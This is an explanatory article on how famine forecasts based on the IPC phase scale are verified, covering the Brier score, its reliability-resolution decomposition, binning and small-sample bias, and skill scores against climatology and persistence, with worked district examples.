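# Scoring probabilistic famine forecasts: the Brier score, the CRPS and skill against a climatological baseline

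## What does a famine forecast predict, and what is it checked against?

A famine forecast predicts how severe hunger will be in a given place weeks or months ahead. Governments, donors and aid agencies use these forecasts to decide where to send food and money in time to prevent deaths. Modern early warning systems emerged after the Sahelian drought of the mid-1970s, and *Five levels of famine prevention* (Howe, Fitzpatrick and Maxwell, 2024) names two main global sources of warning today. The Famine Early Warning Systems Network (FEWS NET) is a US-funded body that dates from 1985 and monitors more than 38 countries. The Integrated Food Security Phase Classification (IPC) is a partnership of 15 humanitarian and intergovernmental organisations. Both report on a scale that is also called the IPC.

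Forecasters increasingly state their warnings as probabilities, which can be scored once the outcome is known. Comparing past forecasts with what later happened is called verification. The usual score for a yes-or-no event is the Brier score; for a quantity, such as the number of people short of food, it is the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS). The outcome used to score a famine forecast is a classification that a group of experts has agreed on, rather than a direct measurement such as a thermometer reading.

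### The five phases and the Famine thresholds

The IPC began in Somalia in 2004, and more than 30 countries now use it. Its scale for acute food insecurity has five phases, which the IPC's *Technical Manual Version 3.1* (2021) defines by the condition of households and by indicative levels of child malnutrition and death:

| Phase | Condition of households | Acutely malnourished children under five | Deaths per 10,000 people per day |
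|---|---|---|---|
| 1 Minimal | Enough food, no unusual coping | Under 5% | Under 0.5 |
| 2 Stressed | Barely enough food; some other essentials out of reach | 5–9.9% | Under 0.5 |
| 3 Crisis | Gaps in food, or enough only by running down assets | 10–14.9%, or above usual | 0.5–0.99 |
| 4 Emergency | Large gaps in food, or emergency measures to fill them | 15–29.9%, or far above usual | 1–1.99, or over twice the reference rate |
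| 5 Catastrophe/Famine | Extreme lack of food, with coping exhausted | 30% or more | 2 or more |

An area is classified in the most severe phase that at least 20 percent of its population has reached or passed. If 12 percent of people are in Phase 4 and 15 percent in Phase 3, the area is in Phase 3, because 27 percent are in Phase 3 or worse but only 12 percent are in Phase 4 or worse. Most food-crisis forecasts predict whether an area will be in Phase 3, 4 or 5, which the literature calls Phase 3+ or "Crisis or worse".

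Analysts use the cut-offs as a guide and can depart from them. In Tete, Mozambique, in 2016, 44 percent of households had a "poor" food consumption score, which on its own would indicate Phase 4 or 5. The analysts chose Phase 3 because diets there rely heavily on cereals and vegetables even in normal years, fewer than 10 percent of households had resorted to emergency coping, and no other evidence pointed to Phase 4.

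Famine, with a capital F, has stricter conditions. At least 20 percent of households must face an extreme lack of food, at least 30 percent of children under five must be acutely malnourished (too thin for their height, or swollen with oedema), and at least two people in every 10,000 must be dying each day from starvation or from malnutrition combined with disease. Violent deaths do not count. In a district of 100,000 people, the death-rate threshold is 20 deaths a day, or 1,800 over the 90 days that a mortality survey typically covers.

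IPC Phase 5 is called Catastrophe for households and Famine for areas, and a household can be in Phase 5 when its area is not. According to the IPC fact sheet (2024), this can happen because the households in Catastrophe make up less than a fifth of the population, or because malnutrition and deaths have not yet reached the Famine thresholds. Food runs out first, then children become acutely malnourished, then people die, so an area can have many starving households and still be classified as Emergency (Phase 4). A report that thousands of people are "in IPC Phase 5" is therefore not evidence that a forecast of Famine came true.

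Analysts classify Famine "with solid evidence" when there is clear evidence that an area has crossed all three thresholds, and "with reasonable evidence" (until recently "Famine Likely") when there is clear evidence for two and they judge that the area has probably crossed the third. According to FEWS NET's *What is the IPC?*, both labels indicate the same severity.

### Who classifies, how often, and for which areas

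In each country, a Technical Working Group classifies each area into a phase. The government hosts the group where feasible, and its members come from ministries, UN agencies and non-governmental organisations. They gather surveys and data on prices, rainfall and harvests, meet for a workshop of about a week, and agree on the phases by consensus. The cycle takes one to three months, excluding planning. Each classification is valid for between a few weeks and a year, and the group carries out a new analysis when one is scheduled or a sudden shock makes one necessary.

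FEWS NET uses the IPC scale and most of the IPC's rules, but it does its own analysis without the multi-partner consensus, so it calls its phases "IPC-compatible". It publishes a map of current conditions and two projection maps that together cover eight months.

Before a classification of Famine is released, a Famine Review Committee of four to six independent experts must also examine the evidence and uphold or reject the finding. This applies to FEWS NET's analyses as well as the IPC's. Governments and international agencies, not the IPC, declare famines, sometimes based on a classification.

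The units are usually districts or regions, though a Working Group can also classify a town, a camp or a group of households. For a Famine classification, the group must number at least 10,000 people. *The integrated food security phase classification system* (2026) points out that most of this work happens far from any famine, which gives forecasters a long record of ordinary and bad seasons to learn from. *A monthly sub-national Harmonized Food Insecurity Dataset for comprehensive analysis* (Machefer, Ronco and colleagues, 2025) assembles that record for 80 countries from June 2007 to May 2024, combining the FEWS NET phases with those of the IPC and its West African counterpart, the Cadre Harmonisé (CH). It has 5,508 units at district level and 1,264 at regional level.

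### The forms a forecast takes

The most common forecast is a single phase for each area, the one that FEWS NET or the IPC thinks most likely. FEWS NET projects up to eight months ahead and the IPC usually three to six. FEWS NET's analysts start from the current situation, write down assumptions about what will happen to people's food and income, and work out from these what households and then whole areas will face (Button, 2026, *AI can boost, not replace, early warning systems that predict hunger crises*). Under the IPC's rules, the projection takes account of aid only if agencies have already planned it and will probably fund and deliver it.

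The most likely phase is easy to map but hard to score as a probability, because it doesn't show how sure the analysts were. If an area has a 45 percent chance of Phase 3, a 40 percent chance of Phase 4 and a 15 percent chance of Phase 2, the map shows Phase 3, just as it would if the chance of Phase 3 were 95 percent.

Famine is seldom the most likely outcome anywhere, so the agencies have a separate worded warning for it. FEWS NET's *Risk of Famine (IPC Phase 5)* uses a five-step scale for the likelihood of a scenario in which Famine is the expected result. FEWS NET makes no statement when the likelihood is "very low" or "low", and announces that the country faces a Risk of Famine when it is "moderate". When it is "high" or "very high", that scenario has become the most likely one, and FEWS NET would classify Famine in its projection. The guidance gives the example of the Horn of Africa,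 where severe drought is always possible and a permanent warning would be useless. FEWS NET therefore issues a warning there only when the chance of severe drought in the projection period rises to moderate and Famine would credibly follow. The statement lasts up to eight months, and FEWS NET reassesses it at least every four months.

That scale has no numbers. The IPC's risk-of-Famine statements are no more precise, referring to a "reasonable probability" of Famine in a worst-case scenario that has a realistic chance of happening. FEWS NET's guidance applies the phrase "risk of Famine" to a country, while the IPC usually applies it to areas. In mid-2026, *Hunger Hotspots* (2026), a joint outlook from the UN food agencies FAO and WFP, listed a risk of Famine in 14 areas of Sudan, four counties of South Sudan and one district of Somalia. Without a stated probability, nobody could say whether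 a hundred such warnings should have been followed by 10 Famines or 40, so nobody could tell whether the warnings were too frequent or too rare.

Other forecasts predict numbers. Every month, FEWS NET estimates how many people will need humanitarian assistance eight months later, often as a range, and IPC projections estimate the population in each phase. These forecasts can be close or far off, whereas a yes-or-no event either happens or does not. A range alone does not give the probability that the true figure will fall inside it.

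Numerical probabilities come mostly from outside FEWS NET and the IPC. Statistical and machine-learning models trained on past classifications produce a probability for each district and date; *CERES* (2026), for instance, gives the probability of Phase 3+ conditions 90 days ahead. Forecasting platforms and tournaments also produce probabilities, by asking a crowd of forecasters a question with a written resolution rule and combining their answers. Analysts at FEWS NET or the IPC could also attach a percentage to a projection, but the published formats do not require one.

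### What the forecaster has to fix in advance

A probability alone is not enough to score a forecast. "A 30 percent chance of famine in Somalia" is vague enough that two honest graders could score it in opposite ways. The forecaster has to settle five things before the outcome is known.

The first step is to define the event being forecast. "Phase 3 or worse" is clear, but "Famine" needs a note on whether reasonable evidence is enough. The IPC's data feed codes Famine with solid evidence as 5 and Famine with reasonable evidence as 6, so a program that searches only for 5 would miss some Famines.

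Administrative districts and FEWS NET's livelihood zones (areas where people get food and income in similar ways) also have different borders, so Machefer and colleagues assigned each zone to the district it overlaps most. They caution that very small zones, and some of the IPC's units in Haiti and Somalia, may be distorted.

A forecast's period should be considered together with its lead time, the interval between issuing the forecast and the period it covers. A forecast for June issued in March is harder to get right than one issued in May, and a grader who averages the two should say so.

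Last is the record that will settle the question. The choice can change the answer a great deal. In Afghanistan, according to *Predicting acute food crises and discovering actionable drivers with causal machine learning* (2026), 90.7 percent of the IPC/CH records show a crisis and only 29.3 percent of the FEWS NET records do. Much of the gap is a matter of dates: the IPC/CH series starts in 2017, in a stretch of frequent crises, and the FEWS NET series in 2011. The record must also be a classification of current conditions, because a later projection is only another forecast. (Classifications can be wrong or missing as well, a difficulty that needs separate treatment.)

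### One district, from forecast to outcome

Suppose that on 1 March a forecaster gives a 70 percent chance that the IPC will classify a district of 200,000 people in Phase 3 or worse for June. The lead time is three months, and the forecaster specifies that the forecast will be checked against the first IPC analysis whose current period includes June.

The Working Group meets in June and classifies the population: 30 percent in Phase 1, 43 percent in Phase 2, 22 percent in Phase 3, 5 percent in Phase 4 and nobody in Phase 5. The district is in Phase 3, because 27 percent of people are in Phase 3 or worse, above the 20 percent line, and only 5 percent are in Phase 4 or worse. The event happened, so the grader records a 1 beside the forecast of 0.70, and the pair makes up one case. Had the Group judged 16,000 of the people in Phase 3 slightly better off, it would have placed 14 percent in that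 phase instead of 22, the total would have been 19 percent and the outcome would have been 0.

In September 2026, the IPC's *SOMALIA: A new risk of Famine arises* (2026) warned of Famine among displaced people in the town of Baidoa, as El Niño flooding threatened to worsen an already severe crisis. In November, the IPC's *SOMALIA: Millions face high levels of acute food insecurity* (2026) reported that the risk was receding. *Baidoa famine risk eases* (Williams, 2026) reports that the group remained in Emergency, and that the extreme flooding had not occurred and was unlikely to before the end of the year.

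The September warning cannot be scored as a false alarm or as a good forecast undone by luck. It specified an event and a group of people, but gave no probability to compare with an outcome of 0 or 1. The November document did not supply the outcome either, because it was an update of a projection, and the IPC's rules allow analysts to prepare an update without new direct evidence on hunger, malnutrition or deaths. Only a classification of current conditions for those months could supply it.

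### The forecasts to beat

Even on a complete set of cases, frequent correct forecasts do not show that the forecaster knew anything, because the event may be common. The share of cases in which it occurs is the base rate. On the Afghan IPC/CH record, someone who always forecasts "crisis" will be right nine times in ten with no knowledge of harvests, prices or war. On the FEWS NET record for the same country, the same forecast is right three times in ten.

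Verification therefore compares a forecasting system with a reference forecast, a simple rule that anyone could have followed at the time. The system has skill only if it beats this reference. The two most important rules both come from weather forecasting.

A climatological forecast uses the past frequency of an event as its probability. If it has rained on 40 percent of past June days in a town, the forecast for any June day there is a 40 percent chance of rain. Suppose that 6 of the last 15 classifications in the invented district were Phase 3 or worse. The climatological forecast is then a 40 percent chance of crisis in June, and in every other period too unless somebody refines it by season. For a quantity such as the number of people in need, the forecast is the whole distribution of past values. Despite the name, a climatological forecast of food crises may use no weather data.

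Persistence assumes that the latest known phase will continue. If the district's last classification before 1 March was Phase 2, persistence predicts Phase 2 for June, and so no crisis. This rule is crude but often hard to beat, because a district's food situation tends to change slowly. Families take years to replace assets they have sold, and wars rarely end within a season.

The forecaster's 70 percent was closer to the June outcome than either rule's forecast. One case is weak evidence, though, and persistence fails whenever a district worsens from Phase 2 to Phase 3. For Famine, the two rules give nearly the same forecast in most areas. The IPC has confirmed Famine in only a handful of places, so climatology gives a probability close to zero almost everywhere, and persistence gives exactly zero in any area not already in Famine.

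## How does the Brier score grade a probability?

The Brier score is the squared difference between a forecast probability and the outcome, with the outcome written as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. For one case with forecast p and outcome y, the score is (p − y)². For a set of N cases it is the average:

Brier score = (1/N) × the sum of (p − y)² over all N cases

The best possible score is 0 and the worst is 1. In the invented district, which turned out to be in crisis, the forecaster's 70 percent scores (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09. The climatological forecast of 40 percent scores 0.36, and persistence, which forecast a 0 percent chance, scores 1. If the Working Group had classified the district in Phase 2 instead, the forecaster would have scored 0.49, climatology 0.16 and persistence 0.

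| Forecast probability | Score if the crisis happens | Score if it does not |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| 0.1 | 0.81 | 0.01 |
| 0.4 | 0.36 | 0.16 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.7 | 0.09 | 0.49 |
| 1 | 0.00 | 1.00 |

Squaring the error penalizes a confident mistake much more heavily than a cautious one. A 10 percent forecast scores 0.81 if the crisis comes and 0.01 if it doesn't.

### Brier's own version is twice as large

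The score is named after Glenn Brier of the US Weather Bureau. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, added up the squared errors over every possible outcome, so a rain forecast has one squared error for "rain" and another for "no rain". A forecast of 70 percent followed by rain scores (0.7 − 1)² + (0.3 − 0)² = 0.18, twice the 0.09 above. With only two outcomes, the two errors are always the same size, so Brier's version is always double the single-error score and runs from 0 to 2.

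Brier's example used ten actual rain forecasts, which scored 0.19 on this scale. It rained on three of the ten occasions, so a forecast of 30 percent every time would have scored 0.42. On the single-answer scale, these scores are 0.095 and 0.21.

Both versions remain in use. Walz, Knippertz and colleagues (2024), in *Physics-based vs. data-driven 24-hour probabilistic forecasts of precipitation*, grade African rain forecasts with the single-answer formula, whereas Resin (2026), in *Calibration in Context*, a study of image classifiers, defines the score as a sum over all the classes. Anyone comparing published scores has to check which formula each paper uses, because on the same cases 0.30 on Brier's scale is a better result than 0.16 on the single-answer scale. A quick way to tell the formulas apart is to score a forecast of 50 percent, which gets 0.25 on the single-answer scale and 0.5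 on Brier's.

### Why an honest probability has the best expected score

Brier wanted a verification method that would "influence the forecaster in no undesirable way". The danger is that forecasters will hedge, meaning that they state a probability other than the one they believe. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, call a score proper if forecasters get their best expected score by stating what they believe, and strictly proper if any other statement gives a worse expected score.

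The Brier score is strictly proper, and the proof takes a few lines. Suppose the true chance of a crisis is q and the forecaster says p. With probability q the crisis happens and the score is (1 − p)². With probability 1 − q it doesn't, and the score is p². The expected score is therefore

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = p² − 2pq + q = (p − q)² + q(1 − q)

where the last step adds and subtracts q². The forecaster has no control over q(1 − q). The other term, (p − q)², is zero when p equals q and positive everywhere else, so the honest forecast is the only best one. The same formula gives the price of a wrong probability, which is the square of the gap. Saying 40 percent when the chance is 30 percent adds 0.01 to the expected score, and saying 100 percent adds 0.49.

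Some simpler measures fail this test. One is the absolute error, the plain distance between forecast and outcome. Its expected value is q + p(1 − 2q), a straight line in p, so the best statement is always at one end. Jolliffe and Stephenson, in *Proper Scores for Probability Forecasts Can Never Be Equitable*, show that under this measure it always pays to move the forecast to 0 or 1, unless the chance is exactly one half. Here are the expected scores when the true chance of a crisis is 30 percent:

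| Stated probability | Brier score | Absolute error | Share of wrong yes-or-no calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| 0.1 | 0.25 | 0.34 | 0.30 |
| 0.3 | 0.21 | 0.42 | 0.30 |
| 0.4 | 0.22 | 0.46 | 0.30 |
| 1 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.70 |

An agency that graded its analysts by absolute error would encourage them to report a zero chance of crisis in every district where they thought the chance was below one half.

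The last column corresponds to percentage accuracy, which treats forecasts above one half as "yes" and those below as "no". *Evaluating probabilistic classifiers* (Dimitriadis, Gneiting and Jordan, 2020) classifies this measure as proper but not strictly proper, because it depends only on which side of one half the forecast falls. An analyst who believes the chance is 60 percent can announce 100 percent and get the same accuracy score. Accuracy also makes forecasts of rare events look better than they are. *The Finley Affair* (Murphy, 1996) recounts how J. P. Finley reported in 1884 that more than 95 percent of an experimental programme's tornado forecasts had been correct. Always forecasting "no tornado" would also have been right almost every time.

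A proper score can still weigh errors differently from a relief agency. Hoessly (2025), in *On misconceptions about the Brier score in binary prediction models*, takes an event with a true chance of 10 percent. A forecast of zero has an expected score of 0.10 and a forecast of 25 percent has 0.1125, so the flat "never" wins, although many people would find the 25 percent more useful. (The logarithmic score, another strictly proper score, has an infinite penalty for a "never" that turns out wrong.)

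### Splitting the score into reliability, resolution and uncertainty

Murphy's *A New Vector Partition of the Probability Score* (1973) splits the average Brier score into three parts that show why a forecaster did well or badly. Suppose a forecaster gives 60 districts a 10 percent chance of Phase 3 or worse and another 40 a 70 percent chance. Crises follow in 9 of the 60 and 24 of the 40.

| | Forecast 0.1 | Forecast 0.7 | All districts |
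|---|---|---|---|
| Districts | 60 | 40 | 100 |
| Crises | 9 | 24 | 33 |
| Observed frequency | 0.15 | 0.60 | 0.33 |
| Average Brier score | 0.13 | 0.25 | 0.178 |
| Squared gap between frequency and forecast | 0.0025 | 0.0100 | 0.0055 |
| Squared gap between frequency and base rate | 0.0324 | 0.0729 | 0.0486 |

The derivation uses the same algebra as the propriety proof. If every district in a group had the forecast P and the event happened in a share f of them, the group's average score is f(1 − P)² + (1 − f)P², which equals (P − f)² + f(1 − f). This gives 0.0025 + 0.1275 = 0.13 for the 60 low-risk districts and 0.01 + 0.24 = 0.25 for the 40 high-risk ones.

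Averaging (P − f)² over all 100 districts gives a reliability of 0.0055. Reliability is the penalty for probabilities that don't match the observed frequencies, so a lower value is better despite the name. Many statisticians prefer to call it miscalibration.

The other piece, f(1 − f), averages 0.1725. It measures how much outcomes still vary inside the groups. Across all 100 districts the variance of the outcomes is 0.33 × 0.67 = 0.2211, and any total variance is the sum of the variance within groups and the variance between them. The variance between the groups is the average squared gap between each group's frequency and the base rate, 0.0486. This is the resolution, and a higher value is better. The 0.2211 is the uncertainty, which *Who has the best probabilities?* (2025), a paper on forecasting tournaments, treats as "the score to beat". Putting the parts together:

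Brier score = reliability − resolution + uncertainty

0.178 = 0.0055 − 0.0486 + 0.2211

Siegert, in *Simplifying and generalising Murphy's Brier score decomposition*, gives a more intuitive interpretation of the same numbers. Replacing each forecast with the observed frequency for that forecast changes 10 percent to 15 and 70 percent to 60, and lowers the score from 0.178 to 0.1725. This decrease is the reliability term. Resolution is the difference between the recalibrated score and the 0.2211 that a constant forecast of 33 percent would have scored.

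In this example recalibration could remove only 0.0055 of a score of 0.178. The forecaster has more to gain from telling districts apart better, but that is much harder. Zhu and Ebert's guide to weather verification explains that statistical correction can always repair reliability but can't improve resolution, which depends on the information behind the forecasts. *Reliability, Sufficiency, and the Decomposition of Proper Scores* (2008) repeats a point from earlier work that reliability alone is easy to achieve. A forecaster who said 33 percent for all 100 districts would have perfect reliability but zero resolution, and the forecasts wouldn't show where to send food.

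Poor reliability can nevertheless cancel the benefit of real knowledge. Siegert (2013), in *Variance estimation for Brier Score decomposition*, describes a forecaster who faces six equally common situations, where the true chance of the event is 5, 15, 25, 35, 45 or 55 percent. The forecaster states the exact chance in the first five but says 100 percent when it is 55. That exaggeration adds 0.45² ÷ 6 = 0.034 to the Brier score, more than the 0.029 that resolution subtracts, so a constant forecast of 30 percent would score better.

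The opposite mistake is to improve reliability regardless of what else gets worse. Resin re-examined a recalibration method that an earlier paper had praised for its low calibration error. On a set of images in ten classes, the method cut miscalibration to a seventh of its original value, but it also made the forecasts distinguish less well between images. As a result, the Brier score more than doubled and the share of wrong labels rose from 5 to 11 percent.

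### The reliability diagram

A reliability diagram plots the observed frequency of the event against the forecast probability. Perfectly reliable forecasts lie on the diagonal, where 10 percent forecasts come true 10 percent of the time. The 100 districts give two points. The one at (0.1, 0.15) is above the diagonal, because crises were more common than forecast, and the one at (0.7, 0.6) is below it. This is the usual pattern of overconfidence, with probabilities too close to 0 and 1. The reliability term is the average squared vertical distance from the points to the diagonal, and the resolution term is their average squared vertical distance from a horizontal line at the base rate. Both averages are weighted by the number of cases.

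Brier published an early version of this comparison as a table of 85 rain forecasts. Rain fell on 7 percent of the occasions when forecasters had put its chance below 20 percent, but on only half of the occasions when they had put it at 80 percent or more. Brier added that the reader needs to know how often forecasters used each probability, and many diagrams now include a small histogram showing this.

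A point can fall off the diagonal by chance. If the forecaster's 70 percent had been exactly right for each of the 40 high-risk districts, the number of crises would be between 24 and 32 about seven times in eight. For the 60 districts at 10 percent, the corresponding range is 3 to 9. The observed counts, 24 and 9, are at the edges of these ranges, so neither is strong evidence of overconfidence. Dimitriadis and colleagues draw such ranges around the diagonal as "consistency bands" and warn that the calculation assumes independent, or at least interchangeable, cases. Neighbouring districts that share a drought are not independent, so the true bands for food crises are probably wider.

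### Bins and small samples

When forecasters choose from a short list of probabilities, the forecasts with the same probability form a group. A statistical model may give 0.137 to one district and 0.142 to the next, so almost every forecast is unique. The usual remedy is to sort forecasts into bins, such as 0 to 10 percent and 10 to 20 percent, and treat each bin as a group.

The choice of bins can change a reliability diagram. Dimitriadis and colleagues plotted 86 daily forecasts of rain at Niamey, Niger, from July to September 2016, using 9, 10 and 11 equal bins. The three diagrams looked drastically different, and the one with 10 bins had a sharp spike near a forecast of 25 percent.

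Grouping forecasts into bins can also stop the three parts from adding up to the Brier score, because the calculation replaces each forecast with its bin's average. *Two Extra Components in the Brier Score Decomposition*, by Stephenson, Coelho and Jolliffe, examines 4,928 forecasts of whether the sea surface in the equatorial Pacific would be warmer than normal. The Brier score was 0.19, but with few bins the three parts added up to as much as 25 percent more. The paper adds two terms for the variation inside the bins and includes them in the resolution.

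Very narrow bins mislead in the other direction. With one case per bin, every observed frequency is 0 or 1, so reliability equals the whole Brier score and resolution equals the uncertainty, as though recalibration could make any forecast perfect. *Estimating reliability and resolution of probability forecasts* finds a milder form of the same bias whenever analysts compute the split from a finite archive. The split then overstates how good the forecasts would be after recalibration.

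Dimitriadis and colleagues choose the bins automatically. Their method sorts the cases by forecast probability and assumes that the true frequency never falls as the forecast rises. Wherever the observed frequency does fall, the method merges the neighbouring cases and averages their outcomes, repeating this until no falls remain. Suppose five districts have forecasts of 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.5 and 0.8 and outcomes of 0, 1, 0, 0 and 1. The district at 0.2 had a crisis and those at 0.3 and 0.5 did not, so the method merges the three into one group with a frequency of ⅓. The estimated frequencies are then 0, ⅓, ⅓, ⅓ and 1. Any two analysts with the same data will get the same groups. If the frequencies already rise with the forecasts, as they do for the 100 districts, the method gives Murphy's numbers exactly.

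For rain at Niamey, it gives these parts:

| Forecast | Brier score | Reliability (miscalibration) | Resolution (discrimination) | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| European physics-based ensemble | 0.266 | 0.066 | 0.044 | 0.244 |
| The same ensemble after statistical correction | 0.232 | 0.018 | 0.030 | 0.244 |
| Extended climatology | 0.234 | 0.022 | 0.032 | 0.244 |
| Logistic regression on past data | 0.206 | 0.017 | 0.056 | 0.244 |

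The ensemble, which the paper calls world-leading, scored worse than a constant forecast of the season's rain frequency would have. But its resolution was higher than the climatology's, so it contained some information about when rain would come. Statistical correction removed most of its miscalibration but also about a third of its resolution. These results come from a single season, so the ranking might change with more data.

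Small samples distort the three parts even when the forecasts aren't binned. Ferro and Fricker (2012), in *A bias-corrected decomposition of the Brier score*, show that the standard calculation overestimates reliability, underestimates uncertainty, and can overestimate or underestimate resolution. It overestimates reliability because even a perfectly calibrated forecaster will have observed frequencies a little off the diagonal, and squaring turns every miss, high or low, into a positive error.

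Their correction subtracts from each group's squared gap an estimate of what chance alone would produce, f(1 − f) ÷ (n − 1), where n is the number of cases in the group. For the 60 low-risk districts that is 0.0022, nearly all of the observed 0.0025. For the 40 high-risk ones it is 0.0062 out of 0.0100. The corrected split is

0.178 = 0.0017 − 0.0471 + 0.2233

so about two-thirds of the apparent unreliability was probably noise. Ferro and Fricker also prove that no version of the split is free of bias. In Siegert's 2013 simulations, with 250 forecasts at a time, the correction cut the average bias in reliability from 0.0032 to −0.0012 and the bias in resolution from 0.0032 to −0.0003. Corrected terms can also come out negative, which makes no sense for a squared distance and signals that the sample is too small.

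### Misreadings of the raw score

A low Brier score does not prove good calibration, though many writers treat it as proof. The score also depends on discrimination and on the difficulty of the cases. *Darts Analysis* (2025) makes this mistake when it says that lower values indicate "better-calibrated predictions", but it also notes that a forecast of 50 percent for a fair coin scores 0.25 although the probability is exactly right. Hoessly simulated two sets of forecasts, one with every probability 0.1 too high and the other with errors of 0.1 that were as often too low as too high. Both had a median score of 0.176, although the first set overstated the average risk by nearly ten percentage points and the second got the average right.

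A Brier score of 0 is not a realistic target. If the true chance of crisis in a district is 30 percent, the best possible forecast is 30 percent, which has an expected score of 0.21. Hoessly regards an observed score of exactly 0 as a warning sign. It requires every forecast to be either 0 or 100 percent and correct, which suggests an error or a model that has memorised its data.

Someone who always forecasts the base rate, p, gets a Brier score of p(1 − p), which is 0.25 when the event happens half the time and lower otherwise. The usual pass mark of 0.25, which is the score for always saying 50 percent, is therefore too easy for most events. On the two Afghan records, with base rates of 90.7 percent (IPC/CH) and 29.3 percent (FEWS NET), the base-rate forecast scores 0.084 and 0.207. A system that scored 0.15 would be worse than the base-rate forecast on the IPC/CH record and better on the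 FEWS NET record. For rare events, the difference between a model's score and the base-rate forecast's can be tiny. *ITU-DESC* (2026), a model of dementia risk for participants in the UK Biobank health study, has a Brier score of 0.021, compared with 0.022 for the base-rate forecast.

A forecaster can be useful and still score close to the base-rate score. Suppose half of a country's districts have a true 30 percent chance of crisis and the other half 40 percent. A forecaster who knows this exactly will have an expected score of 0.225, and someone who says 35 percent everywhere will have 0.2275. The gap is small because the districts don't differ much. Chance can also make a good forecaster look worse than the base rate. When Hoessly simulated 300 cases with true risks between 0 and 20 percent, the perfect forecasts scored worse than the base-rate forecast about 6 percent of the time.

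For the same reasons, scores from places with different base rates can't be used to rank forecasts. In Hoessly's simulations, forecasts of osteoporosis that were 0.1 too high had a median score of 0.064, better than the 0.168 for perfect forecasts of smoking. About 7 percent of people in the underlying survey had osteoporosis and 26 percent smoked. The problem remained when both base rates were 50 percent. Perfect forecasts scored 0.200 when the true risks clustered around one half, while forecasts with random errors of up to 0.2 scored 0.179 when the risks were spread evenly between 0 and 1.

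One proposal is to reweight the cases to a common base rate. *Beyond Benchmark Scores* (2026), an audit of tuberculosis screening models, averages the Brier score separately over cases where the event happened and cases where it didn't, then combines the two averages in fixed proportions. For the 100 districts, the average is 0.286 over the 33 crises and 0.125 over the 67 quiet districts. The combined score would be 0.141 at a base rate of 10 percent and 0.205 at 50 percent.

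The lower of the two scores is the worse performance relative to always forecasting the base rate. At a base rate of 10 percent, always saying 10 percent scores 0.09, which is better than the forecaster's 0.141. At 50 percent, the constant forecast scores 0.25, which is worse than the forecaster's 0.205. The forecasts are the same in both cases, but at the lower base rate only about a quarter of the 70 percent warnings would come true. *Performance metrics in machine learning* (2026) cautions more generally that a reliability diagram from one mix of cases does not guarantee calibration in another.

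Reweighting keeps the forecasts fixed, but a competent forecaster in a calmer country would have issued lower probabilities. It can also undermine the incentive to forecast honestly. *Discrimination, Calibration, and Ranking* (2026) shows that when weights are chosen to remove the influence of the base rate, the true probability is generally no longer the best forecast. The more common remedy is the skill score, which compares each forecaster with a reference forecast for the same cases.

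## How is skill against climatology calculated, and which climatology should be used?

The Brier skill score compares a forecast's Brier score with that of a reference forecast on the same cases:

Brier skill score = 1 − (Brier score of the forecast ÷ Brier score of the reference)

The skill score is 1 for a perfect forecast and 0 for one that only matches the reference. The forecasts for the 100 districts in the previous section had a Brier score of 0.178, compared with 0.2211 for a constant forecast of 33 percent, the districts' base rate. Their skill score is 1 − 0.178 ÷ 0.2211 = 0.195, so their mean squared error was about a fifth lower than the constant forecast's.

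When the reference is the sample's own base rate, its Brier score is the uncertainty term in Murphy's split. Substituting the three parts gives

Brier skill score = 1 − (reliability − resolution + uncertainty) ÷ uncertainty = (resolution − reliability) ÷ uncertainty

For the 100 districts, skill is (0.0486 − 0.0055) ÷ 0.2211, which is 0.195 again. Skill is positive only if resolution is larger than the reliability penalty. For the European rain forecasts at Niamey, resolution is smaller, and skill is (0.044 − 0.066) ÷ 0.244, or −0.09.

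A constant forecast r taken from another source, such as earlier years, scores (r − b)² + b(1 − b), where b is the base rate of the graded cases. The algebra is the same as in the propriety proof. If crises had occurred in 25 percent of past cases, the reference would have scored 0.2275 on the 100 districts and the forecaster's skill would have been 0.22. The score is lowest when r = b, so the sample's own base rate is the hardest constant forecast to beat. Nobody could have issued that forecast, because it depends on outcomes that were not yet known.

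### A score with no floor

EUMeTrain's *Skill Scores*, a training page for meteorologists, explains that skill scores run from minus infinity to 1. The lack of a lower limit matters most when the event is rare or nearly universal, because the reference then makes almost no error. If one district in 100 has a crisis and a forecaster says 15 percent for all of them, the forecaster's Brier score is 0.0295. That looks excellent, but always forecasting 1 percent scores 0.0099, so the forecaster's skill is about −2. If no district has a crisis, the reference error is zero and the skill score is undefined.

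A skill of 1 is also unattainable. Wheatcroft (2019), in *Interpreting the skill score form of forecast performance metrics*, objects that the score expresses a forecast's gain over the baseline as a share of the gain from knowing every outcome in advance. A forecaster who knows the exact chance of crisis in every district, 30 percent in half of them and 40 percent in the rest, has an expected skill of only 0.011, and the score doesn't show that the forecast can't be improved.

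Wheatcroft's other complaint is that skill scores are biased in small samples. If two forecasting systems have random errors that are equally large on average, the skill of one relative to the other should be zero. Yet the expected skill score, calculated from squared errors on N forecasts, is −2 ÷ (N − 2), which is −0.25 for 10 forecasts and −0.02 for 100. Wheatcroft found bias in the Brier skill score too and prefers the difference between the two scores, which is unbiased. For the 100 districts the difference is 0.043.

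### When honesty stops paying

If the reference score is a fixed number, calculated from data other than the outcomes being graded, the skill score is just the Brier score on a different scale, and honest forecasts still do best. If the reference is the sample's own base rate, each outcome changes both the reference score and the forecaster's error, so the skill score is proper only in very large samples. Jolliffe and Stephenson credit this result to a 1973 paper by Murphy. Mason (2008), in *Understanding forecast verification statistics*, cites Murphy, as well as Gneiting and Raftery, for the wider point that many skill scores in atmospheric science are not strictly proper.

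When skill is measured against the base rate of the outcomes being scored, a small sample can reward a forecaster for misstating a probability. Suppose an agency scores forecasts for five districts. Four results are in, one crisis and three quiet outcomes, and the forecaster thinks the fifth district has an even chance of a crisis. If a crisis comes, the base rate will be 2 in 5 and the reference forecast's squared errors will total 1.2. If it doesn't, the base rate will be 1 in 5 and they will total 0.8. The formula divides the forecaster's squared error by this total, so an error lowers the score more in the quiet case. The forecaster therefore gets the best expected skill by saying 40 percent instead of 50. With 100 districts and 33 crises among the first 99, the best forecast for the last is 49.6 percent, so the distortion is negligible.

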